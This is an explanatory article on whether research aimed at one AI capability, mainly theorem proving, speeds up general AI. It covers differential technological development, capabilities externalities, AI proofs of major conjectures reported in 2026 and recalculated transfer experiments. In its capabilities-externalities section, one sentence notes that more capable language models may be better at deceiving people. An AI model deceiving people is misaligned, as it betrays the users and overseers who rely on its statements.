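# Does research on a narrow AI capability have different effects from general AI capability research?

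## What is the difference between narrow and general capability research?

Narrow capability research is artificial intelligence (AI) research whose stated target is one ability or one field, such as proving theorems or predicting the shapes of proteins. General capability research aims to make AI systems better across many unrelated tasks. The two have become harder to tell apart since the time when most AI systems did one job each, because companies now build general-purpose models, single systems that people use for anything from tax questions to programming. These are usually large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text. A team that wants a better theorem prover can start from the same model as a team that wants a better office assistant, and can improve it by much the same training. It is therefore an open question whether narrow research still has different effects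 on the world from general research. The answer depends largely on spillover, meaning any effect of research on progress outside its target, whether through models, methods, tools, people or money.

### What a capability is

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on moving abilities from one model to another, defines a capability as a measurable behaviour. The definition needs a collection of questions Q, a collection P of prompts in which to put them, a metric m that scores the model's answers, and a baseline score τ. A model has the capability if its average score,

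$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\left[m(q,p)\right] \geq \tau,$$

stays significantly above the baseline and survives small changes of wording. For theorem proving, Q would hold statements of theorems, and m would be 1 for a correct proof and 0 for anything else.

On this definition, the breadth of a capability depends on what someone puts into Q. Research is general to the extent that it raises scores on many collections of questions that have little in common. Narrow and general are therefore two ends of a scale, and people can disagree about where a field falls on it. For example, "mathematics" can mean school arithmetic or research topology, and a model may improve at one without improving at the other.

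*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) gives a different, philosophical account, in which a model has a capability to do something, roughly, just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The two accounts differ on models that could do something but ordinarily don't. For such cases, *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which the right prompt or some steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training. Suppose training on mathematics raises a model's score on legal puzzles. The training may have built a new ability, or it may only have taught the model to work through problems step by step, bringing out an ability it already had. Users get a better legal assistant in both cases, but gains from bringing out latent ability presumably run out sooner.

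### Three senses of "narrow"

People call AI research narrow because of its target, the system it builds, or the method it uses. The same research can be narrow in one of these senses but not in another.

Researchers can pursue the same narrow target with a specialised system or a general one, as they have with the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. In 2024 Google DeepMind attempted them with AlphaProof, a specialised system that only writes proofs in a formal language. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores from versions of general-purpose language models, which wrote their proofs in ordinary English.

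A specialised system can also come out of a general method. AlphaProof learned to prove theorems with an algorithm that DeepMind had earlier used to master chess and Go, and that algorithm is not specific to theorems. By contrast, the procedure that the Chinese mathematician Wu Wenjun devised in the 1970s turns a statement in geometry into polynomial equations and checks by algebra whether the conclusion follows. Wu's procedure is narrow in its target, its system and its method, and it has no obvious use in unrelated tasks such as writing a business plan.

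Narrow research can also contribute to a general-purpose product. For example, a program that converts textbook theorems into practice problems is useful only for mathematics, but a company can train a general-purpose model on those problems and sell that model for all kinds of uses.

A team that says "we only work on mathematics" has named its target, but not the system or the method. Of the three, the target is the most likely to appear in a press release or grant application. To judge whether the work will improve AI in other fields, readers need to know what model the team is training and whether anyone else could use its method.

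### Why the distinction matters for the long-term future

The difference matters mainly because many researchers think that AI far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, unless its developers first learn how to control it. Learning that takes years of research and testing. General acceleration, the time by which a piece of research brings forward more capable general-purpose AI, leaves less time for this work. Much of what people hope to get from AI, such as new medicines or reliable software, looks like a set of separate abilities. If narrow research could deliver them without general acceleration, the world would get those benefits without losing time to learn how to control AI.

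This argument has two weaknesses. Extra time helps only if people use it for safety work, and research labeled "narrow" may still cause as much acceleration as general research.

The argument applies an older idea, "differential technological development", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). It is the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom thought governments probably cannot prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence the rate of progress and perhaps the order in which technologies arrive. In biotechnology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Bostrom counted developments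 that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg illustrates the idea with a historical example. Long sea voyages didn't strictly have to come before vaccines, and if vaccines had come first, the New World might have escaped its great epidemics. He adds that bans tend to fail when people can develop a technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives to have it are strong, and when many parties are involved. Software has at least the first two of these features.

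Sandberg also worked on the fullest statement of the policy. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, recommend using the ways in which technologies reduce one another's risks, by changing their relative timing. Sandbrink and colleagues sort technologies into four categories:

- Risk-increasing technologies cause harm gradually or could cause a catastrophe.
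- Safety technologies modify a risky technology so that it does less harm, as carbon capture does for a coal plant.
- Defensive technologies lower the risk without touching the risky technology, as a vaccine does for an engineered virus.
- Substitute technologies give similar benefits at less risk, as low-emission energy does for fossil fuel.

People who favour narrow AI mostly hope that it will substitute for general-purpose AI. For example, a specialised theorem prover would do the work for which people would otherwise want a general-purpose AI mathematician. But this lowers risk only to the extent that people use the prover instead of the general-purpose model. If companies build the prover and keep developing the general-purpose model at the same speed, the prover hasn't delayed general-purpose AI. Nielsen (2024) describes the larger problem in similar terms, as one of aligning the institutions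 of a liberal society, including the market, with differential technological development.

Sandbrink and colleagues say the policy is useful in practice only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. They find that both are sometimes possible, and they present the approach as one perspective among several. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but keeps both conditions. For narrow AI research, the first condition is harder to meet, because the most important effect is spillover, which by definition falls outside the project's aims.

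### The case for wanting general AI sooner

Not everyone considers general acceleration harmful. Bostrom himself, in the same 2002 discussion, called early superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field) desirable. He reasoned that humanity must face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, while a superintelligence could help with other dangers, for instance by shortening the time between the development of a new weapon and a defence against it.

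Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a different argument that considers only people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which in this case is ordinary ageing and disease. In a crude example with invented figures, a person with 40 years left might accept a 90 per cent chance of death for a 10 per cent chance of 1,000 healthy years, because the gamble has an expected value of 100 years. Bostrom's models also account for progress in safety, discounting of the future, differences in quality of life, and the diminishing value of each extra year of life. They still suggest that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. For many parameter settings, the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to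 the abstract as reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

The conclusion depends heavily on whose interests are counted. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will find the gamble much less attractive, because those generations would lose little from a delay but would never exist if humanity went extinct. Bostrom concedes in the introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the paper leaves out this impersonal perspective, along with other factors that an overall judgement would need. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

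This disagreement affects whether the spillover counts as good or bad, but not how large it is. If mathematics research brings general-purpose AI forward by a month, people who fear AI will count that as a harm, and people who expect it to cure them will count it as a benefit. Both groups need to know whether the research would actually have that effect. Even Bostrom, who favors a fast schedule, values time for safety at the end, since he includes a pause before deployment.

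### Capabilities externalities

Safety researchers have found the same problem in their own work. A capabilities externality is an unintended gain in general AI ability from work done for another purpose. The term comes up throughout *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts that the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks co-wrote. The series raises the concern that some safety research speeds up the arrival of the systems it is meant to make safe.

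The series uses image recognition as its standard example. Models that classify ordinary pictures more accurately also tend to be better at anomaly detection, which means noticing when a picture is unlike anything in their training. A researcher can therefore report "safety progress" just by building a better classifier. The series calls for methods that improve anomaly detection beyond what a model's accuracy already predicts. According to the series, if the existing trend held, even a perfect classifier would score only about 88 per cent on the usual measure of anomaly detection, where guessing scores 50 per cent, so better classifiers alone would not solve the problem.

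The advice to researchers is to measure a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety, because intuition is a poor guide. They should also define their target narrowly. Hendrycks prefers work on honesty (a model states what it holds to be true) to work on truthfulness, which usually also includes accuracy, a general capability. Researchers should favour areas where safety and general capabilities rarely move together, such as resistance to images that an attacker has altered to fool a model, and use models' existing abilities before trying to improve them. For automated moral philosophy, the aim is a model that is superhuman at moral philosophy but not at research in general, and the posts warn that badly directed work could fail to produce one.

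The series allows an exception to this advice if safety research one day becomes impossible without some gain in capability, which could then be worth accepting. Greater capability can also both help and harm safety. AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* observes that a more capable language model is better at avoiding harmful answers but may also be better at deceiving people.

The most useful part of the series for understanding narrow research is its attempt to say which capabilities are general. Its list includes reasoning, planning, optimisation and doing research, and excludes specialised downstream uses such as climate modelling. Mathematics does not fit either category. Proving a theorem about prime numbers is a very specialised task, but a model that learns to do it may be learning to reason, which is on the list.

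### How models learn mathematics, and why it is the main test case

Developers mostly use two kinds of training to make a language model better at mathematics. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers collect problems with worked solutions and adjust the model to make each successive word of the solution more probable. For a problem x with solution y*, training raises log p(y* | x). This method requires solutions that a person or another model has already written.

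Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers to raise their expected reward, E[r(x, y)], where x is the problem and y is the model's answer. For example, the model might write sixteen attempts at one problem. A program scores them, and an update then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. Nobody has to supply a worked solution, so the model can find approaches that no example contained.

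The training then depends on how the model's answers are scored. A verifiable reward is a training signal that a program can compute, such as whether the final answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. These checks are fast and inexpensive, and a model cannot raise its score by sounding pleasing, as it might with a human rater. They can still be crude, because a check on the final number also rewards a lucky guess.

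Lean removes most of that crudeness. It is a programming language in which a mathematician, or a model, can write a theorem and its proof as code. A small core program accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so a persuasive argument with a gap in it fails. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, so a person still has to read it.

This is why mathematics makes a good test case. Researchers can use the same check to reward a model during training and to measure afterwards whether it has improved. Many of the problems and proofs are public, so outsiders can repeat experiments on whether training in mathematics improves a model at other things, even though the leading companies keep much of their training recipes private. Those companies also pursue mathematics hard and treat olympiad medals as news, so researchers can study commercial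 motives as well as technical effects.

The same features make mathematics unusual. Code comes close, since programs can test other programs, and so do the parts of cyber security where an attack either works or fails. Biology is less similar, because laboratory tests of whether a model's proposed drug works may take months.

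## What does progress in AI mathematics pay, and to whom?

The case for narrow research needs a benefit to weigh against any acceleration of general AI capabilities it causes. In mathematics, the obvious benefit is answers to problems that people had failed to solve for decades. AI companies and their staff announced several within a few weeks in the autumn of 2026. The value of these answers is much less clear, since hardly anyone understands the proofs yet and most of the theorems have no direct use outside mathematics.

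The most famous of these results came from a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model. OpenAI attributes the others to an "internal frontier model" and says it also evaluates such models on other sciences. The results therefore came from applying broadly capable models to mathematics. They don't show whether a specialised theorem prover like AlphaProof could have produced them.

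### What the companies announced, and who has checked it

On 6 October OpenAI released results on open problems. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026) reported 372 major problems solved or advanced, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) counted 722 manuscripts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said the company was supplying Lean versions of "many" of the proofs and would add more, but gave no number. Where there is no Lean version, a specialist has to check the manuscript by reading it. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, so the model can probably write such papers much faster than specialists can check them.

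On 26 October the company announced three more results. One is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, posed by Christopher Sogge in 1991, about how waves even out when averaged over time. By OpenAI's account, the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Sōichi Kakeya asked in 1917 how small an area a needle can sweep while turning to point in every direction, and the area turns out to be as small as one likes. The modern conjecture is, roughly, that if the needle has some thickness, the space it sweeps shrinks only very slowly as the needle gets thinner. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had already proved the three-dimensional case (Quanta Magazine, *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture*, 2025). OpenAI published its manuscript for mathematicians to examine and explain.

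The second result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle starts from a formula with n variables, each either true or false, and a list of short conditions such as "A or B or not C". The task is to find out whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes 2ⁿ steps, which for 100 variables is about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Better methods exist, but the hypothesis says that on the hardest formulas every method needs at least

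$$2^{cn}$$

steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. OpenAI claims an algorithm that takes only subexponential time, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n. The algorithm even counts the solutions exactly, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* (2026).

OpenAI says that its model found the disproof on 16 October and that a Lean version was ready a day later. It asked Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, to review the work with Ryan Williams of MIT. Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026), published two days after the announcement, still treated all three October results as awaiting confirmation.

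OpenAI handled the third result, in physics, more secretively. Yang–Mills theory is the set of equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", which rules out particles without mass. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists. It gave its 1,147-page proof to five physicists under David Gross and let them decide when to publish it. Woit (2026), in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, objected to the secrecy and argued that only one of the five, Arthur Jaffe, was an expert in rigorous constructions of this kind.

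The five said they were satisfied on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, states the right problem, and published the code. They did not publish the written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand". Outsiders can now check that the theorem is true but cannot read the argument in ordinary mathematical language.

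### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on 20 November saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, says that certain inputs at which a formula called the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line. It implies that the prime numbers stray as little as possible from their predicted average spacing. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had suggested a month before the note that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050.

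Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of transformations and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude supplied. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he held back a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages because nobody could read it. He released 17 million lines of Lean instead and promised to write the argument up properly once he understands it.

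Reviewers still had to confirm that the formal statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis and that no extra assumption had been added. They could compare the statement with one that Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already written for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

Someone outside Alpöge's circle has very probably done this checking and found the proof correct, though press reports disagree. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* quotes a joint statement of 21 November in which the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, and the organisation that develops Lean certified both the statement and the proof as correct. This direct quotation from named reviewers is better evidence than Hindustan Times' general remark on 25 November that nobody had yet reported checking the proof. The Clay Mathematics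 Institute, which offers a million dollars for each Millennium problem, will wait longer, because its rules require two years in print and general acceptance among mathematicians.

Even when a Lean proof is correct, readers can be misled about why the theorem is true. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code for OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. But a mathematician who studied the paper to learn how the verified proof worked would have learned a different argument.

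### What follows outside mathematics

The Riemann proof has no immediate practical applications, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says his method also proves the generalised hypothesis, on which large parts of number theory and some results in computing depend. Those results would become unconditional, but people who needed them already treated them as true. For example, the generalised hypothesis guarantees that a certain fast test for prime numbers never makes a mistake. Programmers have long used a randomised version of that test, with a chance of error too small to matter.

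Yang–Mills theory is a similar case. Its predictions already match experiments to great precision, so physicists trusted it without a proof. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the result a "very important milestone" but told Mint it was unlikely to change how physicists work. A proof of the mass gap might help explain why quarks bind together into protons and neutrons. Witten guesses such a proof is far off, because the existence proof built on techniques from the 1980s and the mass gap has no comparable starting point.

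The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis could matter more, because it contradicts what most computer scientists believed. Hundreds of papers, in fields from databases to computational biology, assume the hypothesis. Many use it to argue that some task can't be done much faster than it is now. If the disproof holds, those arguments fail, and researchers have a reason to look for algorithms they had thought impossible.

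A subexponential algorithm would not by itself make existing software faster. "Subexponential" describes how running time grows as formulas get very large, and it covers algorithms that are useless in practice. For example, an algorithm that takes 2 to the power n/log₂ n steps on a formula with n variables is subexponential, but with 1,000 variables it would still need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, as many as trying every combination of values for 100 variables. The new algorithm may also have fixed overhead that makes it slower than existing programs on any formula that fits in a computer. Those programs already do well on many large formulas from chip design and scheduling, because formulas that arise in practice are rarely the worst cases, and the hypothesis concerns only those.

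The disproof also would not settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions has a quick method for finding them. "Quick" here means that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of n, a much stricter requirement than subexponential time. Encryption would not automatically fail either. The widely used RSA system depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Subexponential factoring methods have existed for decades, and engineers choose keys long enough to withstand them.

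### Proving that software works

A better candidate for a practical payoff is the use of machine-checked proof on software. Programmers normally test a program by running it on some inputs, which cannot rule out a failure on the others. A proof can cover every input. The programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program f must do, in the form

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x)).$$

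This means that for every input x that meets condition P, the output f(x) has the required relation Q to x. For a program that sorts lists, P would be the condition that x is a list of numbers, and Q would be the requirement that the output contains exactly the same numbers in ascending order. Someone then proves the statement in Lean, and Lean checks the proof the same way it checks a proof about primes.

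People are still responsible for the specification. If the programmer forgot to require that the output contain exactly the same numbers as the input, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. The proof must also be about the program that customers run. Engineers often prove things about a simplified model of a program, and then must also show that the real code behaves like the model.

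Both limits appear in a project described by the security company zkSecurity, which used Lean to prove properties of FRI, a cryptographic protocol that lets one party convince another that a large body of data has a required mathematical form. The proof covers the protocol as a research paper defines it. The company says possible further work includes proving that an actual implementation behaves the same way and calculating how often a cheater would pass the check in concrete cases. It also says that users who want to rely on the result must learn to read the Lean definitions and statements, though perhaps not the proofs.

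AI could make this kind of work much cheaper, because writing the proof takes scarce experts a long time. Lean can reject whatever a model gets wrong, so the customer would not have to trust the model. The tools are also moving in this direction. Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* includes software and hardware verification alongside mathematics in the mission of Lean's developers, and sets them the target of handling proofs a million lines long. The Riemann proof is seventeen times that length. The Lean FRO timeline records the October 2025 release of Velvet, a verifier for programs that work by changing stored values step by step, as most commercial software does.

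The autumn results are good evidence that models can write very long Lean proofs, but weaker evidence about the cost of reliable software, which also depends on writing correct specifications and connecting them to messy existing code.

### Answers and understanding

Many mathematicians reply that counting solved problems measures the wrong thing. Their first organised statement, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), came out on 2 June, before the autumn results. A working group of 16 people drafted it over eight months, following a conference in Leiden in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and its *Signatories* page later listed 4,443 names.

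The declaration holds that a proof should both make a conclusion certain and explain why it is true. It also asks that named people take responsibility for each result, and that anyone be able, in principle, to verify an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment. The drafters fear that AI will flood reviewers with plausible errors, hide the human work its results draw on, and steer research towards whatever machines do well. They want mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and keep publishing in peer-reviewed journals, and funders to support public laboratories independent of industry. They also advise governments not to rely on press releases.

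By those standards, Alpöge's release does well on certainty but badly on explanation. He put his name to the proof and published code that others could check, but he could not fully explain why it works. Brian Conrad of Stanford called releasing a proof that its author did not understand "frankly completely outrageous", Hindustan Times reports. James Maynard of Oxford was almost sure the proof was correct, but said mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true.

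Maynard had also signed a sharper protest on 11 September, a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. Tao, who also signed, published it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories argue that the companies are harming mathematics by pushing to solve problems as a benchmark. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because nobody could do it without new ideas. Other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. If a model can produce the solution without passing on the ideas, a solved problem no longer indicates that anyone understands more. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another signatory, compared this to dropping someone on the summit of Everest by air, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*.

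In remarks that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Tao also describes good open problems as a resource that AI is mining "in a non-renewable fashion". Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now attract enough computing power to solve it before the original project has matured. Researchers would then have reason to keep promising ideas secret, despite a long tradition of open science. This harm could occur even if every machine proof were correct and well explained.

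In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao looked forward to using AI to work on thousands of problems at once and study the outcomes statistically, which no human team could do. The medallists' declaration also acknowledges that AI could speed up real understanding, and says the outcome depends on the people who control AI.

Other mathematicians welcome the results more openly. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians have always built on theorems they had not fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages that no one person can absorb. He compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great challenge but is now done by satellite, and nobody regrets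 the change. The comparison fits people who only need to use a theorem, as a sailor only needs a position, but it fits mathematicians less well because they say they were looking for the explanation.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich who also responded there, agrees that understanding is the aim but thinks the medallists are too easy on their own profession. Universities and journals have rewarded the number of published results for decades, he writes, so it is odd to object when machines become good at producing them. He also questions the assumption that AI will remain skilled only at proving theorems. If models learn to explain their proofs well, much of the present complaint will no longer apply, although Tao's worry about the supply of problems will remain.

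Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago thinks a proof without an explanation is a beginning. He defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who declined to join the protest, once learned something from a problem that was already solved. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove, at about the age of 11, a case of Fermat's Last Theorem that Leonhard Euler had settled more than 200 years before. He failed, but he discovered a general pattern in the differences between successive powers. Solved problems are evidently still useful to a beginner who doesn't know the solution, but they are less useful to a young researcher who needs to be first in order to get a job.

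OpenAI has responded to the criticism mainly by changing how it releases results. It consults an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, has promised to pay for workshops on understanding AI proofs, and says it wants to give scientists access to the model itself. Engadget reports that OpenAI will claim no academic credit for the October results and will leave that credit to the people who write the explanations. But OpenAI gave selected experts early access to the Yang–Mills proof even though the same advisory group had recommended against this practice, which it said creates unequal access and lends the company the experts' reputation.

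This arrangement also divides the work unevenly. The company spends a few hours of computing on an average result, and specialists may then spend months working out what it means. Some will enjoy the work and be the first to explain an important theorem, while others will find that the problem they had planned a career around has already been solved.

AI companies gain publicity and possibly better general-purpose models, which would be worth more. The Leiden Declaration notes that developers also use automatically checked proofs to train general-purpose models, often on the assumption that skill in proving theorems will extend to reasoning in general. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026), written by one of the declaration's drafters, says the industry has committed extraordinary resources to that idea. If the assumption is correct, companies can sell the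 improved models to customers who have no interest in theorems.

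## Does training a model on mathematics make it better at other things?

Experiments on small open models suggest that AI developers are partly right to expect skill in mathematics to extend to other work, an effect researchers call transfer. Training on mathematics usually makes a model better at science questions and often at code. It does little for everyday tasks such as answering questions about a passage, and some kinds of training make a model much worse at them.

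### An audit of models tuned for reasoning

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used twelve tests in three groups:

- The mathematics tests were MATH500, OlympiadBench, and the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).
- The "other reasoning" tests were GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming), ACPBench (planning) and HeadQA (exams for healthcare specialists).
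- The "non-reasoning" tests were CoQA (questions about a passage, asked as a conversation), IFEval (following exact instructions), HaluEval (spotting invented facts) and MC-TACO (common sense about time).

To compare models that had improved by different amounts, they defined a Transferability Index. It starts from the relative gain on each test b, which is the change in score divided by the score before tuning. The average relative gain over a group g of tests is

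$$G_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\frac{s'_b - s_b}{s_b},$$

where n is the number of tests in the group, and $s_b$ and $s'_b$ are the scores on test b before and after tuning. The index is this average as a percentage of the same average for mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{G_g}{G_{\text{math}}}.$$

An index of 50 means relative gains on the group were half as large as in mathematics. A negative index means the model got worse on average.

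The team published the index for 15 tuned models. Nine were trained with supervised fine-tuning, and all nine got worse on the non-reasoning tests, with indices from −3.1 to −166.3. Of the six trained with reinforcement learning, five have a positive published index. One of those five is doubtful, because the paper gives 38.9 for General-Reasoner, but the model's printed scores work out at about −6.5.

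On the reasoning tests outside mathematics, 14 of the 15 models, including eight of the nine that learned by supervised fine-tuning, have a positive index, which indicates transfer. Huan and colleagues conclude that most models good at mathematics "fail to transfer their gains to other domains", but that is true only of the non-reasoning tests. For anyone worried about spillover into general AI ability, the reasoning tests matter more, because they cover science, code and planning rather than conversation about a passage.

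The audit cannot show that mathematics caused these gains, because the models differ in size, starting point and training material. General-Reasoner, for example, was also trained on chemistry and business questions.

### The same problems, two kinds of training

Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with about 14 billion adjustable numbers that had been trained on text but not as an assistant. They then trained copies of it on the same 47,000 mathematics problems.

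One copy was trained by reinforcement learning. It generated 16 attempts at each problem and was rewarded for correct final answers, using GRPO, an algorithm DeepSeek had introduced in its own work on mathematics. Two other copies were trained by supervised fine-tuning on solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B that reached the right answer. One copy's solutions included the larger model's long "thinking" before the answer, and the other's were written without it.

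The table gives average scores in per cent. Two of the paper's averages for other reasoning, 60.0 and 45.2, do not match its individual scores, so the table uses the corrected values of 51.0 and 44.1.

| Tests | Before training | Supervised, long solutions | Supervised, short solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
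| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

All three copies improved at mathematics and other reasoning. Only the copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved on the non-reasoning tests, while the other two scored much lower on them than before.

Some of the training problems came from MATH, the collection that MATH500 is also drawn from, so the gain on MATH500 may partly reflect familiar material. This would exaggerate the improvement in mathematics and make transfer look smaller than it is. Transfer could also be overstated, because Qwen's developers do not publish the text they first trained the model on. If that text included questions from the science or coding tests, the mathematical training may have helped the model recall answers it had already seen.

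### Working out the index by hand

The model trained by reinforcement learning has a published index of 29.3 on the non-reasoning tests. To check it, start with mathematics. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 13.0 to 55.7, a relative gain of 42.7 ÷ 13.0 = 3.285. The gains on AIME 2025, MATH500 and OlympiadBench were 3.086, 0.454 and 0.211, so the average for mathematics is 1.759. The non-reasoning scores were:

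| Test | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.820 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 0.093 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 0.012 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 0.140 |

These average 0.516, and

$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{non}} = \frac{0.516}{1.759}\times 100 = 29.3.$$

CoQA supplies 88 per cent of the total. Without it, the average relative gain is 0.0816 and the index falls to 4.6.

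The formula gives great weight to any test on which the model had a low starting score. The highest non-reasoning index in the audit, 104.5, belongs to a small model whose score rose from 0.3 to 1.3 per cent on CoQA and from 1.1 to 2.1 per cent on HaluEval, but fell on the other two tests. Low starting scores distort plain percentage-point changes less. The model in the controlled experiment gained an average of 26.2 percentage points in mathematics and 7.6 on the non-reasoning tests, or 4.0 without CoQA.

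Even the CoQA gain may not reflect better reading comprehension. Huan and colleagues also tested the official Qwen3-14B, which can either write out long reasoning before it answers or answer directly. It scored 2.6 on CoQA with the reasoning and 44.1 without it. The model has the same knowledge in both modes, so the score must depend heavily on the style of the answer.

The main claim, that models tuned by reinforcement learning "generalize well across domains", is therefore too strong for everyday tasks. In this experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved performance on these tasks and perhaps improved it slightly. The damage from supervised fine-tuning remains when CoQA is excluded, with the index for long solutions moving only from −41.2 to −37.4. But some of this damage may be a matter of style. The official model's HaluEval score falls from 70.7 to 5.5 when it thinks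 first, though thinking first does not make it forget facts. A developer could probably fix a problem of style more easily than restore lost knowledge.

The published values of the index for other reasoning do not match the printed scores, which is a worse problem. The paper gives 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for supervised fine-tuning on long solutions, but recalculating them from the scores gives 83.9 and 85.7, which reverses the order. ACPBench accounts for most of both recalculated figures. The base model scored 10.7 per cent on its multiple-choice questions, whereas guessing would score 25 per cent if each question had four options, so the model was probably failing to answer in the expected form. Without ACPBench, the index is 15.0 for reinforcement learning and −0.5 for supervised fine-tuning.

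The scores on the three remaining tests are better evidence. Reinforcement learning added 15.1 points in graduate-level science, 10.9 in programming and 2.6 in the healthcare exams. The average gain of 9.5 points is a little more than a third of the gain in mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning on long solutions added 13.3 points in science but lowered the scores in programming by 7.8 and in healthcare by 2.8. The two methods improved science about equally, and reinforcement learning's advantage was mainly in programming. Huan and colleagues report only one model for each kind of training, so a second run could give somewhat different figures.

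### Why supervised fine-tuning does more damage

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. They looked for changes inside the model and in its output.

To measure internal changes, they recorded the activity in the model's layers as it processed test questions, reduced it to its two main directions of variation, and calculated how far the average position moved during training. On mathematics questions it moved 8.5 units under reinforcement learning and 19.2 under supervised fine-tuning on long solutions. On the non-reasoning tests the shifts were almost the same, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though the models' average scores were 53.2 and 21.1. Internal movement, at least as measured here, therefore doesn't account for the largest gap in performance.

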